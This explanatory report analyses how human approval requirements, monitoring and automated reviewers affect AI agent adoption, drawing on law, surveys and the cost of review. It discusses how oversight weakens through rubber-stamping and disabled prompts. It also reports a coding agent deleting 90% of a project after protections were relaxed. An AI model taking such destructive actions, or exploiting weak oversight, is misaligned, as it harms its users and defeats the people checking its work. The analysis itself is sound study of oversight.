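# Do human approval requirements slow or speed the adoption of autonomous AI agents?

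## What human approval and adoption mean

A human approval requirement is a rule that a person must approve an AI system's action or decision before it takes effect. Such rules come from laws, company policies and product settings. They matter most for AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 asked for approval while the agent was running.

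People disagree about whether human approval requirements slow or speed the adoption of AI agents. Having a person approve each step takes time, but that person may also be the reason a cautious firm uses an agent at all. People also make claims about approval that go beyond speed. Some regard it as a safety measure, because reviewers refuse enough harmful actions to reduce the damage agents do. Others see it as a liability shield, because a person's signature moves legal responsibility away from the company behind the agent. Still others say it enables riskier deployment, because a firm with a reviewer gives an agent work it would otherwise withhold. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a reviewer who catches nothing might still protect the firm in court.

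### Agents and actions

There is no consensus on what an agent is, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a workable definition in its study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026): an agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. An action is one step the agent takes through a tool.

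Suppose a shop gives a customer service agent tools to look up orders, send emails and issue refunds, similar to the examples in OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*. The shop is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work, and the company that developed the agent is the provider. When a customer reports that a $60 kettle arrived broken, the agent looks up the order, issues a refund and emails a confirmation. A mistaken lookup changes nothing, but the shop cannot unsend an email and may struggle to get a refund back. IMDA lists sending communications and making payments among the irreversible actions for which companies should consider requiring approval. OpenAI advises human oversight of large refunds only until confidence in the agent grows.

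The shop can restrain this agent by taking away its refund tool or by requiring a person's approval before each use. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat these as separate design choices in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. In their account, even a highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every step.

### Four arrangements with one name

Companies use the phrase "human in the loop" for very different jobs. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, applies it both to users who approve actions and to experts who review responses offline. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, the industry analyst Fern Halper argues that taking part in the reasoning differs from clicking "approved" on the result.

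| Arrangement | What happens to the $60 refund | What the person can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | The agent prepares the refund and pauses. An employee sees an approval prompt, a message asking whether to allow or refuse this one action. | This refund |
| Approving a plan | The agent first lists its steps: check the order, refund $60, email the customer. An employee accepts or edits the list, and the agent then proceeds without asking again. | A bad approach, though not a slip in carrying it out |
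| Reviewing finished output | The agent refunds the money and sends the email. An employee reads the case afterwards. | A repeat of the same mistake |
| Monitoring | The agent works through the queue while an employee watches and can stop it at any time. | Whatever has not yet happened when the employee notices a problem |

In the survey by Wang and colleagues, most products with approval prompts ask about single commands. Some products involve the user at more than one stage. Devin, a coding agent, asks its user to approve a plan and later to review the finished code. Approval can also depend on a threshold. A demonstration refund agent from the software company DBOS handles cheap orders alone and emails an administrator for a decision when an order exceeds a set cost.

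Reviewing output works better for some tasks than for others. A programmer can read an agent's finished code before releasing it, so a late check still prevents harm. But in the kettle case, the customer already has the money by the time anyone reviews the output.

Reviewers also behave differently depending on what they are asked to approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of requests to approve a single action. Users may reject a plan as a matter of taste, and most single commands are harmless, so this difference does not show that plan approval is safer. It is still a good reason not to apply findings about plan approval to the approval of single actions.

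Monitoring differs from all the forms of approval because the agent does not wait. TechTarget reports that Cognizant, an IT services company, distinguishes a human "in the loop", who must sign off on an agent's transaction, from a human "on the loop", who steps in when something needs review. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces scales of this sort back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for operating undersea equipment remotely. Feng and colleagues offer a modern version with five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

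### Who imposes the requirement

A legislator can require human involvement, as Article 14 of the EU AI Act does for high-risk systems, which face the Act's strictest duties short of a ban. A customer or an insurer can make approval a condition of doing business. In a forum thread for Shopify developers, *What guardrails are truly essential for safe autonomous refunds*, a developer asks which safeguards would make merchants comfortable removing manual approval of refunds up to about $200. This is one anecdote, but it shows pressure for approval coming from buyers rather than from a law. An employer can require approval through company policy, as Cognizant does. A software company can make approval the default setting. Claude Code long asked users before running commands or modifying files, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes.

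A finding about one kind of approval requirement may not hold for another. Firms that choose approval presumably put it where a reviewer costs little or reassures a lot. Even if those firms use agents heavily, a law requiring approval might not have the same effect on firms that had decided against it. Users can also turn off a default. By Anthropic's count, 62% of Claude Code users have either run it with permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that operate a computer. Users could not opt out of a legal requirement this way, so the delay that researchers measure under a default probably understates the delay under a law. Measurements under a default could also understate a law's safety benefit, since a law might bring training and penalties that make reviewers more careful.

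In its February 2026 study, Anthropic argues against requiring humans to approve every action, on the ground that this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The main evidence is that experienced users approve fewer individual actions and interrupt the agent more. Those users could turn off the default approval requirement, and they were mostly doing software work, where people can test the result before releasing it. Anthropic also sells the product. Its argument may be right, but it applies a finding about a product default to a legal mandate. Applying most of the other evidence on approval to a mandate would require the same extrapolation, because that evidence concerns rules that firms and users chose for themselves.

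### Three measures of adoption

Adoption covers how many organisations use agents, how much work the agents do, and how much authority they have to act alone. Each of these can change without the others. Salivio (2026), in *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key*, reported on a survey of 1,100 developers and technology professionals by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Workplace use of agents rose from 31% to 59% in a year. Yet 63% of respondents rarely or never let agents complete tasks without human intervention, and 60% said that company policy did not allow agents to make unapproved system changes. Because the survey counted people, it is only a rough guide to how many organisations use agents.

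The amount of work has grown too, at least in programming. Anthropic put average use of Claude Code at 20 hours per user per week, based on sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. It also found that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, where programmers store and share code, had more than doubled since late 2025.

Authority is the hardest of the three to pin down, and the surveys give wildly different answers:

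- PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026) describes a May 2026 survey of 60 technology executives at large US firms, none of which fully allowed autonomous action.
- The accounting firm EY and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,754 business and government leaders, and 41% said that agents could make or approve material business decisions, according to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026).
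- Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reported that over half of 3,600 decision-makers said their AI could act on its own.

The surveys asked different people different questions. An agent that "can act on its own" may only be sending meeting reminders. *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* (Plumb, 2026) reported a narrower measure, the share of agent-using organisations that let agents make some changes to live systems without human review, or plan to within a year. That share fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August. Because it includes plans, it partly measures sentiment, and such a large change in one month is a reason for caution about either number.

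The same approval rule can raise one measure of adoption and lower another. If a law required a person to approve every refund an agent proposes, a shop owner who had refused to let software handle money might feel safe enough to buy an agent. A second shop, whose agent had been issuing refunds alone, would have to assign an employee to approve them. More shops would then use agents, but the average agent would have less authority. The total work done by agents could rise or fall, depending on how much the first shop delegates and whether the second cuts back.

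### Slower or faster than what

How approval affects speed depends on what would happen without it. Suppose, in an invented example, that the shop receives 400 refund requests a day. With no agent, employees spend four minutes on each, or almost 27 hours in total. If an agent prepares every refund and an employee spends 30 seconds approving each one, the work takes three hours and 20 minutes. An agent acting alone needs no staff time for routine cases. If software checks the refunds and passes one in twenty to an employee, the employee spends ten minutes a day on them. Approving every refund therefore saves more than 23 hours of staff time a day compared with having no agent, but takes over three hours more than either of the other options.

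Whether an approval requirement expands or reduces an agent's authority also depends on what the agent was allowed to do before. In the PYMNTS survey, every wholesale firm limited agents to looking up information. Only 5% of retailers let agents carry out actions, and those retailers required human approval. If a firm has withheld its refund tool from an agent, granting access with an approval requirement would expand what the agent can do.

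Surveys about delay often leave unclear what the delay is compared with. IBM and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,667 senior executives between April and June 2026, and 75% reported that governance, risk or compliance had delayed AI-driven action, according to EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026). Some of these firms might have used no agents at all without those controls, even if the controls delayed action compared with an agent free to act. The figure also doesn't separate approval from other forms of compliance.

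Whether to use a human or a software reviewer became a practical question only recently. Wang and colleagues found in April 2026 that no product in their survey relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe. On August 14, Anthropic began using an automated reviewer by default in new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. The reviewer is a model that allows or blocks actions in a person's place. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the product goes back to asking the user. Evidence that human approval is better than leaving an agent unchecked would not help these users choose between a human and an automated reviewer.

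### Two hard cases

An employee at the shop sees the prompt for the $60 refund and clicks "always allow". The next day the agent refunds $900 without a prompt. The employee approved only the first refund, but the click also created a standing permission that covered the second. Within that permission, the agent has authority to act alone, whatever the company's policy calls it. Wang and colleagues point out that each such click widens what the agent may do, and they found no principled mechanism in these products for narrowing it again.

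Products can limit the damage by making permissions expire. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, one of the case studies in IMDA's framework, keeps approval for file edits only until the session ends. Approval for a shell command is permanent for that project or command, but a suspicious command triggers a new prompt even if the user has already allowed similar ones. An equivalent rule at the shop would let small refunds through but require approval for the $900 one.

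In the other case, a manager signs 500 of the agent's refund decisions in a batch each evening. This is approval if the refunds wait for the signature. If the agent already issued them during the day, the manager is only reviewing them afterward. Even when the refunds wait, a manager who spends an hour on the batch has about seven seconds for each decision. The same approval rule would apply to a manager who studies every case, but its effect on harm may be quite different.

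IMDA suggests that companies track how often reviewers override an agent and how quickly they respond, because very few overrides or very fast responses can signal rubber-stamping. Neither measure proves it, since all 500 of the agent's decisions may have been sound. The shop also can't learn the catch rate, the share of harmful decisions that the manager refused, from a signature on the batch. It would need to know how many of the 500 decisions were harmful and how many of those the manager refused.

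## What the law requires of human overseers

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight only of high-risk systems, so it does not require a shop manager to approve an agent's refunds. Even for high-risk systems, it has no general rule that a person must approve each action. An employer whose agent ranks job applicants will have to appoint someone who can understand the agent, overrule it and stop it, but that person need not approve every ranking. These duties begin in December 2027 at the earliest, so no one can yet have measured their effect on adoption. A few narrower laws do require a human decision in each case, including California's rule on health insurers' denials of medical care.

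### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Article 14 mainly binds the provider. The July 2026 amendments to the Act did not change the article's five paragraphs. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text.

Under paragraph 1, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The article does not define "effectively" by a catch rate or any other number. Under paragraph 2, the oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. Such misuse might include employers skipping a review that the instructions call for.

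Paragraph 3 requires oversight to match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. A more autonomous agent therefore needs stronger oversight. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

Paragraph 4 lists what the overseer must be able to do. The right-hand column below applies the list to an invented case, in which an agent ranks 600 applications for a warehouse job and emails the rejections.

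| What the overseer must be able to do | What it could mean for the hiring agent |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that the agent reads scanned CVs badly, and notice when it scores them all near zero |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that a score of 92 can make a weak application look strong |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know whether 92 measures a match with the job advert or a prediction of performance |
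| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Put a rejected applicant back on the shortlist |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | Halt the agent before it emails the remaining rejections |

These are all abilities that the provider's system must give the overseer "as appropriate and proportionate". The paragraph does not require the agent to wait while the overseer uses them. An approval prompt would provide some of these abilities, but so would monitoring with a stop button.

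Article 14 arguably still requires approval in practice for some actions. If the hiring agent rejects 300 people overnight, a recruiter can reinstate any of them the next morning, as long as the job is still open. But if an action does irreversible harm, an overseer who can only override it afterward has little power over it, so a provider could reasonably conclude that the agent must pause for approval before taking such an action. I'd be surprised if regulators never took this view, but the wording does not settle the matter, and the duties have not yet applied to anyone.

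Paragraph 4 also mentions automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's advice even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. It singles out systems that give people recommendations to decide on, as an agent does when it submits proposals for approval. However, the provider only has to enable overseers to stay aware of the tendency. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that this focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. It also examines how hard the awareness requirement would be to enforce. An inspector can check that a warning appears on the screen, but not whether a tired recruiter still has it in mind after hundreds of applications.

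Only paragraph 5 requires approval. It applies to remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. If a stadium's cameras matched a visitor to a list of banned fans, and the law allowed such a system, two employees would each have to confirm the match before anyone turned the visitor away. EU or national law can waive this check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where mistakes can be especially harmful to the person misidentified.

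The best textual evidence that Article 14 contains no general approval requirement is that legislators explicitly required human confirmation before action in paragraph 5 but not in paragraph 4.

### The deployer's duty to appoint someone

Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, a guide for practitioners, divides responsibility for oversight between the provider and the deployer. The provider designs the controls, such as a stop button, and Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign people with the competence, training and authority to use them. A junior recruiter who needs a director's consent to change a ranking would probably lack the authority.

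Neither article sets a minimum time per case or a maximum number of cases per overseer. If a manager had seven seconds to review each decision by a high-risk system, as the shop's manager did for each refund, a regulator who objected would have to argue from general words such as "effectively" and "competence".

Approval can nevertheless become a legal duty through the provider's instructions. Article 26(1) requires deployers of a high-risk system to follow those instructions when using it. If the provider of the hiring agent specifies that a recruiter must confirm every rejection, an employer who switches that step off risks breaking the law. In an ordinary product, the same step would be a default the user could change. Much of the Act's effect on approval may therefore depend on what cautious providers write in their instructions.

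### Which agents the duties cover

The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, explains in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act* that the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are broad enough to include them. An agent must meet the high-risk requirements only if it qualifies as a high-risk system. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

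A system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. It can be a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety law already regulates and that must undergo an independent assessment. Or it can be intended for a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and essential services. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), that list is exhaustive, and the Commission can change it only through a delegated act, a measure it adopts under powers the Act gives it.

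An agent that sorts job applicants is on the list of high-risk systems. The European Commission's example is a tool that compares CVs with job descriptions and produces a "top 5" for recruiters. The recruiters can override it, but the tool is still high-risk because its rankings are a primary input to their decisions. A provider could not avoid this classification by having one agent read the CVs, another score them and another write the shortlist, because the Commission would assess the combination as a single system. Article 6(3) can exempt some narrow hiring tasks from the high-risk category.

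An agent that fixes code and the shop's refund agent are not on the list of high-risk uses. Other laws still apply to both, including the limits on automated decisions in Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The legal category "high-risk" is a poor guide to how much damage an agent can do. A coding agent with access to a company's live database could delete it in seconds without falling under Article 14, while a tool that only produces a list of names does fall under it. Much of the usage data on approval comes from coding agents such as Claude Code, whose work Article 14 does not cover.

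A product can move onto the high-risk list if its use changes. One of the European Commission's examples is a system that assigns work to a law firm's associates according to their billing hours and how quickly they answer emails. A coding agent that assigned bugs to programmers based on their past speed would look similar. An employer who uses a general-purpose agent that was not high-risk to rank applicants also changes its intended purpose, and the Commission warns that this can give a deployer the obligations of a provider.

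If a company also markets its agent as suitable for almost any task and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the agent's purpose. Excluding hiring in the terms of service would not be enough if advertisements promoted the agent for it. Providers of general office agents may therefore have to choose between clearly excluding high-risk uses and meeting all the high-risk requirements. If they exclude hiring, fewer employers will use agents for it, but the cause would be the combined requirements, of which human oversight is only one.

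Some of this awkwardness comes from the Act's age. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that the EU adopted the Act before agents came into wide use, and argues that it faces significant obstacles in dealing with them. Article 14 refers to interpreting and disregarding an output, which suits a system that advises a person. An agent's output may be an email that someone has already received, when it is too late for the overseer to disregard it.

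### Guidance and standards still in draft

The European Commission's draft classification guidelines help a firm work out whether its system is high-risk. The Commission leaves how to oversee such a system to later guidelines. It published the draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

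Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has issued its own advice, the *Human oversight guideline* (2025), for use until European standards are ready. Those standards may matter more to firms than the wording of Article 14, because once the EU formally recognises a standard, a provider's system that follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers.

A draft European standard on human oversight appeared in August 2026, in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), published by the German standards body. It sorts oversight measures into three categories:

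- retrospective review, after the system has acted
- intervention triggered by an alert
- continuous monitoring

The draft has no separate category for approval of every action, though approval could fall under alerts, for instance if an agent held an unusual action until someone responded. The draft also has clauses on cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible and on overseers' reaction time and overload. For remote biometric identification, by contrast, it includes technical measures to prevent the release of identifications that no one has reviewed.

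If the final standard keeps this structure, a provider could follow it without having people approve each step, and compliance would take less staff time than a general approval requirement. The draft also includes a clause on testing for automation bias, which goes beyond Article 14's call for awareness of it. DIN listed a public comment period that ran until 7 October 2026, so the text may change.

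### When the duties begin

For the uses listed in Annex III, the high-risk duties would originally have begun on 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them less than a week before that date. The Official Journal text on EUR-Lex, the EU's online law database, sets the new dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applicants
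- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products

The Regulation's stated reasons are that standards and national authorities were late and that firms' costs could rise significantly if the rules took effect without them.

Under the amended Article 111, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a high-risk system introduced before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company that releases a hiring agent in November 2027 could keep selling it without meeting the new duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Avoiding such a change may be hard if the agent's provider regularly replaces the underlying model, and firms will want to know whether a new model counts as a significant change.

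Any claim that Articles 14 and 26 have slowed or sped up agent adoption is therefore a forecast. Firms may already be preparing for the duties or delaying projects because of them. A survey could detect this, but it would be measuring a reaction to rules whose guidelines and standards are unfinished. The IBM survey on delays from governance, risk and compliance ended in June 2026, before the duties began, so it cannot show the effect of having them in force. Even in 2028, researchers will have to separate new systems that must comply from older ones that don't have to.

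### Singapore, South Korea and US federal agencies

Singapore's guidance comes closer to calling for approval of individual actions. IMDA's voluntary framework for agentic AI advises companies to define checkpoints at which an agent must stop and wait for a person. It suggests checkpoints for irreversible actions, high-stakes decisions and behaviour that is unusual for the agent, and it also allows for limits set by users. At the shop, an agent that tried to open the payroll database would trigger a checkpoint even though reading a file is reversible. IMDA wants approval requests to be short and clear because a long technical log is of little use to a reviewer. Since companies choose whether to follow this advice, their experience would not show what a legal mandate does.

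South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, requires human management and supervision of "high-impact" AI, including systems used in hiring, loan screening and health care. Like Article 14, it imposes a general duty of supervision and does not require a person to approve each output. The government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines. South Korea is an early but weak test of how such a mandate affects adoption, because firms have been under the duty for less than a year and face little threat of punishment.

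In the United States, the White House's Office of Management and Budget set rules for federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025. The rules apply to high-impact AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must ensure suitable human oversight, train the people who operate the system and, where practicable, provide a fail-safe that limits the risk of serious harm. The memorandum also does not require human approval in every case. It governs the agencies' own use of AI, so a private firm that buys a coding agent has no duties under it.

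### Laws that require a human decision

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, is much stricter. It bars health insurers from letting an AI tool deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, must make that decision. The clinician must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances, so signing a batch of denials would not be enough.

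An insurer can still use an agent to collect records, summarise them and suggest an answer, but it cannot save clinicians' time by letting the agent decide to deny care. California also sets deadlines for these decisions, generally five business days for ordinary requests and 72 hours for urgent ones. An insurer that receives more requests than its clinicians can review has to hire more clinicians or deny less care.

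A similar Arizona law, House Bill 2175, took effect in mid-2026. Before an insurer denies care as medically unnecessary, its medical director must review the case individually and exercise independent medical judgment. Both laws protect patients against wrongful refusals, but they are not designed to catch an agent that wrongly approves a treatment.

These laws impose true approval requirements, and California's has been in force long enough to study. Researchers could compare how insurers use AI to review claims in California and in states without such a rule. Comparing California before and after 2025 would be less useful, because the state already let only licensed clinicians issue denials based on medical necessity. Senate Bill 1120 clarified that software could not replace them, so insurers that had always followed the older rule may have had little to change.

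## How approval slows agents down

An approval requirement limits how much time an agent can save, because a faster agent does not make its reviewer any faster. Few researchers have measured the delay directly, but simple arithmetic shows how large it can get and when it is worth accepting. The same arithmetic applies whether the requirement comes from a law, a company policy or a product default, though these differ in how easily people can avoid them.

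### The limit on speed

Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes. An agent does it in 6 minutes, and a person then spends 9 minutes approving the work. Without approval, the agent is ten times as fast as the person. With approval, the task takes 15 minutes and the gain is only fourfold:

speed-up = person's time ÷ (agent's time + approval time) = 60 ÷ (6 + 9) = 4

If a new agent does the task in 3 minutes, the gain without approval doubles to twentyfold, but the gain with approval rises only to fivefold. The 9 minutes of approval would remain even if the agent finished instantly, so the gain can never exceed 60 ÷ 9, or about 6.7-fold. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

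Approval therefore takes up a larger share of the total time as agents improve, rising from 60% with the first agent to 75% with the second. A firm that hardly noticed its approval policy last year may find that the same policy now causes most of its delays.

At 9 minutes per approval, one reviewer can approve at most 6.7 tasks an hour, however many agents are running. The reviewer can approve one task while another agent works, but two agents are enough to keep the reviewer busy all the time, so a third would not increase the number of tasks completed.

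These figures hold only if the reviewer is always available. If the reviewer is at lunch for an hour when the agent finishes, the task takes 75 minutes, longer than doing it by hand, though it still uses only 9 minutes of staff time. The wait can be much longer at night. Anthropic says that Nuro, a self-driving technology company, runs research agents overnight and has engineers review the finished code in the morning. If one of those agents had to ask permission for a command at 1 a.m. and nobody saw the prompt until 9 a.m., it would wait eight hours for a decision that takes seconds.

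### How many agents one person can review

Approving actions one at a time uses up a reviewer's time even faster. If an agent takes 200 actions an hour and each needs 30 seconds of review, an hour of its work requires 100 minutes of review, so one reviewer cannot keep up. Since the agent has to wait for each decision, it slows to 75 actions an hour, even with a reviewer who does nothing else.

If only 5% of the actions need approval, the agent sends 10 requests an hour, which take 5 minutes to review. One person can then serve 12 agents:

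agents per reviewer = 60 minutes ÷ (actions per hour × share needing approval × minutes per review)

Twelve agents is an upper limit, since it leaves the reviewer no time for breaks or for requests that need more thought. Requests also bunch together, and when three agents send them at once, the third waits a minute before the reviewer looks at its request. A reviewer who spends 40 minutes of each hour on approvals can serve eight agents.

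A large firm reaches these limits quickly. If its agents make 5,000 decisions a day, reviewing each for 30 seconds takes almost 42 hours, the daily work of more than five full-time employees.

Reviewers can also easily increase their capacity by working faster. Cutting each review from 30 seconds to 15 doubles the number of agents one reviewer can handle, without breaking a rule that requires only that a person approve. The EU AI Act sets no minimum review time, and if a company's policy doesn't set one either, its busiest reviewers can make the same cut.

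### When a prompt is worth its cost

Some delay is worth accepting if the reviewer prevents enough harm. A prompt pays for itself when:

catch rate × chance of harm × size of harm > cost of review

An approval prompt is worthwhile if the average loss the reviewer prevents is greater than the cost of the review. An action with a 0.1% chance of causing a $5,000 loss costs the firm $5 on average each time an agent takes it without review. A 30-second review by someone who costs the firm $60 an hour costs $0.50. Whether the prompt is worthwhile depends on how often the reviewer would refuse a harmful action.

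| Catch rate | Average loss prevented per prompt | Gain or loss after paying for review | Smallest harm that justifies a prompt, at a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $4.50 | $4.00 gain | about $560 |
| 14% | $0.70 | $0.20 gain | about $3,570 |
| 5% | $0.25 | $0.25 loss | $10,000 |

The break-even catch rate is 10%. The 90% rate in the table assumes a very careful reviewer. The two lower rates are close to what Anthropic measured among paid testers, overall and after 50 or more prompts. If those rates hold in ordinary work, a prompt that is worth answering at the start of a session could cost more than it saves by the end.

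The formula also explains why firms set approval thresholds. Suppose 2% of a shop's refunds are mistakes and the manager catches 14% of them. Reviewing a $60 refund then prevents an average loss of about $0.17, which is less than the $0.50 cost of the review. Reviewing a $900 refund prevents an average loss of $2.52. A shop with these numbers should let its agent issue small refunds without approval and require approval for large ones.

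The formula counts the reviewer's wages, but not the harm when reviewers sometimes refuse actions that were fine or when a customer waits an hour for a refund. It also treats the catch rate as fixed, although each extra prompt may make the reviewer less careful with all the others. For example, a reviewer who answers 40 prompts a day with a catch rate of 14% gains the firm $8 a day after costs. If the firm adds 60 more prompts of the same kind and the catch rate drops to 5%, it loses $25 a day in total, and the original 40 prompts now lose money too.

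In other cases the formula understates the value of approval. A firm that could not survive a $10 million loss would reasonably pay more than the average loss to avoid it. When an agent leaks customers' data, much of the harm falls on the customers, so a firm that counts only its own losses will review too little. This is the main economic argument for a legal mandate, but a mandate helps those customers only if reviewers catch the harmful actions.

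### Measurements of delay

The most direct evidence on output comes from Claude Code's auto mode, in which an automated reviewer replaces most approval prompts. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes that a programmer submits for others to review). If auto mode caused the whole difference, it cut the time per pull request by a fifth (1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8).

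A saving of one fifth is plausible but much smaller than the difference between a fourfold and a tenfold gain in the example above. Removing approval prompts doesn't reduce the time programmers spend deciding what to build and reading finished code. In other jobs, approval may take up a larger or smaller share of the work.

The 25% is weak evidence of auto mode's effect, because the teams chose to adopt it. Teams that try new features early may already have been producing more code, or may have had more work that suits long unattended runs. The count also treats a one-line fix the same as a major feature and ignores quality. The figure could also understate how much approval slows people who answer every prompt, because some of the users in the comparison had probably already switched their prompts off. Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, could get a better estimate by turning auto mode on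 for randomly chosen teams, or by comparing the same teams before and after it became the default in August 2026.

Surveys of company policy suggest that delay is common, but their questions cover more than approval. In IBM (2026), 75% of executives said that governance, risk or compliance delayed AI-driven action, but they may have meant a slow legal review or missing audit records. The survey also found other sources of delay, with 40% saying that when results showed an opportunity to improve, their organisation discussed decisions but delayed acting on them.

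IBM's results also show that approval rules can be unclear. While 73% of the executives had defined where human oversight was non-negotiable, only 61% said that their firm had clearly defined who or what may make each decision and applied those rules consistently. An employee who does not know whether an agent needs permission may wait for a manager's approval even when no policy requires it. Clearer rules could shorten that delay without reducing oversight.

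Among executives whose organisations report stronger results, IBM found that 96% said AI outputs could trigger actions autonomously, compared with 40% of other executives. Their organisations took eight months to extend a successful project across the company, while the others took 13.5. These executives were also nearly four times as likely to say they could quickly pause or redirect an AI system without disrupting operations. This fits the idea that firms move faster when they monitor agents and stop them if necessary than when they require approval. But firms with better data and staff would probably get stronger results and trust their agents more, whatever their approval policy. The results are also self-reported.

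Pogorelec reported that in the Vanson Bourne survey of 3,600 managers at companies with over $500 million in revenue, 87% said AI initiatives needed faster authorisation for the company to stay competitive. An "initiative" sounds more like a whole project than a single agent action such as a refund, so many of these managers may have wanted a committee to approve projects sooner. Of the managers who wanted faster authorisation, 91% (about 79% of all respondents) also wanted more effective approval, monitoring and control, so they seem to object to slow authorisation more than to authorisation itself. When asked about their highest priorities, 45% named strong governance and access controls, and 26% named deploying AI as quickly as possible.

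The survey is part of the AI Reality Report from Avanade, an IT consultancy, according to Gadgets Magazine's *79 Percent of APAC Firms Say AI Spending Is Too Incremental* (2026). Avanade sells help with AI projects, so it benefits if managers feel their firms are moving too slowly and with too little control.

Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), a survey report for the data-governance company AvePoint, found that nearly nine in ten organisations had postponed AI deployments, by almost six months on average, mainly because of data security and governance. This delay comes before an agent does any work. A firm that spends six months securing its files before letting an agent act alone will adopt agents later than a firm that starts at once. But if the firm that starts at once has someone approve every action for years, it could lose more time overall.

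### How users escape the prompts

When a product requires approval by default, many users switch it off to avoid the delay. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. This is not necessarily reckless, since some of these sessions may run on isolated machines where the agent can do little damage.

Other users keep the prompts but write exceptions. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing permission for shell commands, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Almost all of these users had given the agent nearly unlimited use of the shell. About 5% of active users allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that starts a particular programming language, such as Python. Anthropic treats the two kinds of permission as practically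 equivalent because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that too many uninformative approval prompts drive users to always allow an agent's actions. They collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to make a sensible decision. For instance, a user who approves the command "python3 setup.py" sees the script's name but not what the script will do.

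A single exception can go wrong. In one report, a user of Cursor, another coding agent, turned off delete protection so the agent could clear out duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Users had let the agent act without asking in 28% of these reports, and a similar share of Claude Code sessions, 25%, start with prompts off. This comparison gives no sign that harm was far more common without prompts, possibly because users who did see prompts often approved the harmful action anyway. It is a rough comparison, since the reports cover 13 products and mostly an earlier period, and they cannot show how much switching prompts off increases harm.

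A strict approval rule can catch fewer harmful actions than a moderate one. For example, if a coding agent asks 100 programmers to approve every action, 25 might switch the prompts off and catch nothing. The other 75 might answer so many prompts that they catch only 5% of harmful actions, so the group as a whole would catch 3.75%. If the agent asked only about actions that look risky, all 100 might leave the prompts on and catch 14% of the harmful actions they are shown. The moderate rule would then catch more overall if it flagged at least 27% of harmful actions, since 14% of 27% is about 3.8%. If it flagged fewer, the strict rule would catch more, even with a quarter of the programmers switching the prompts off.

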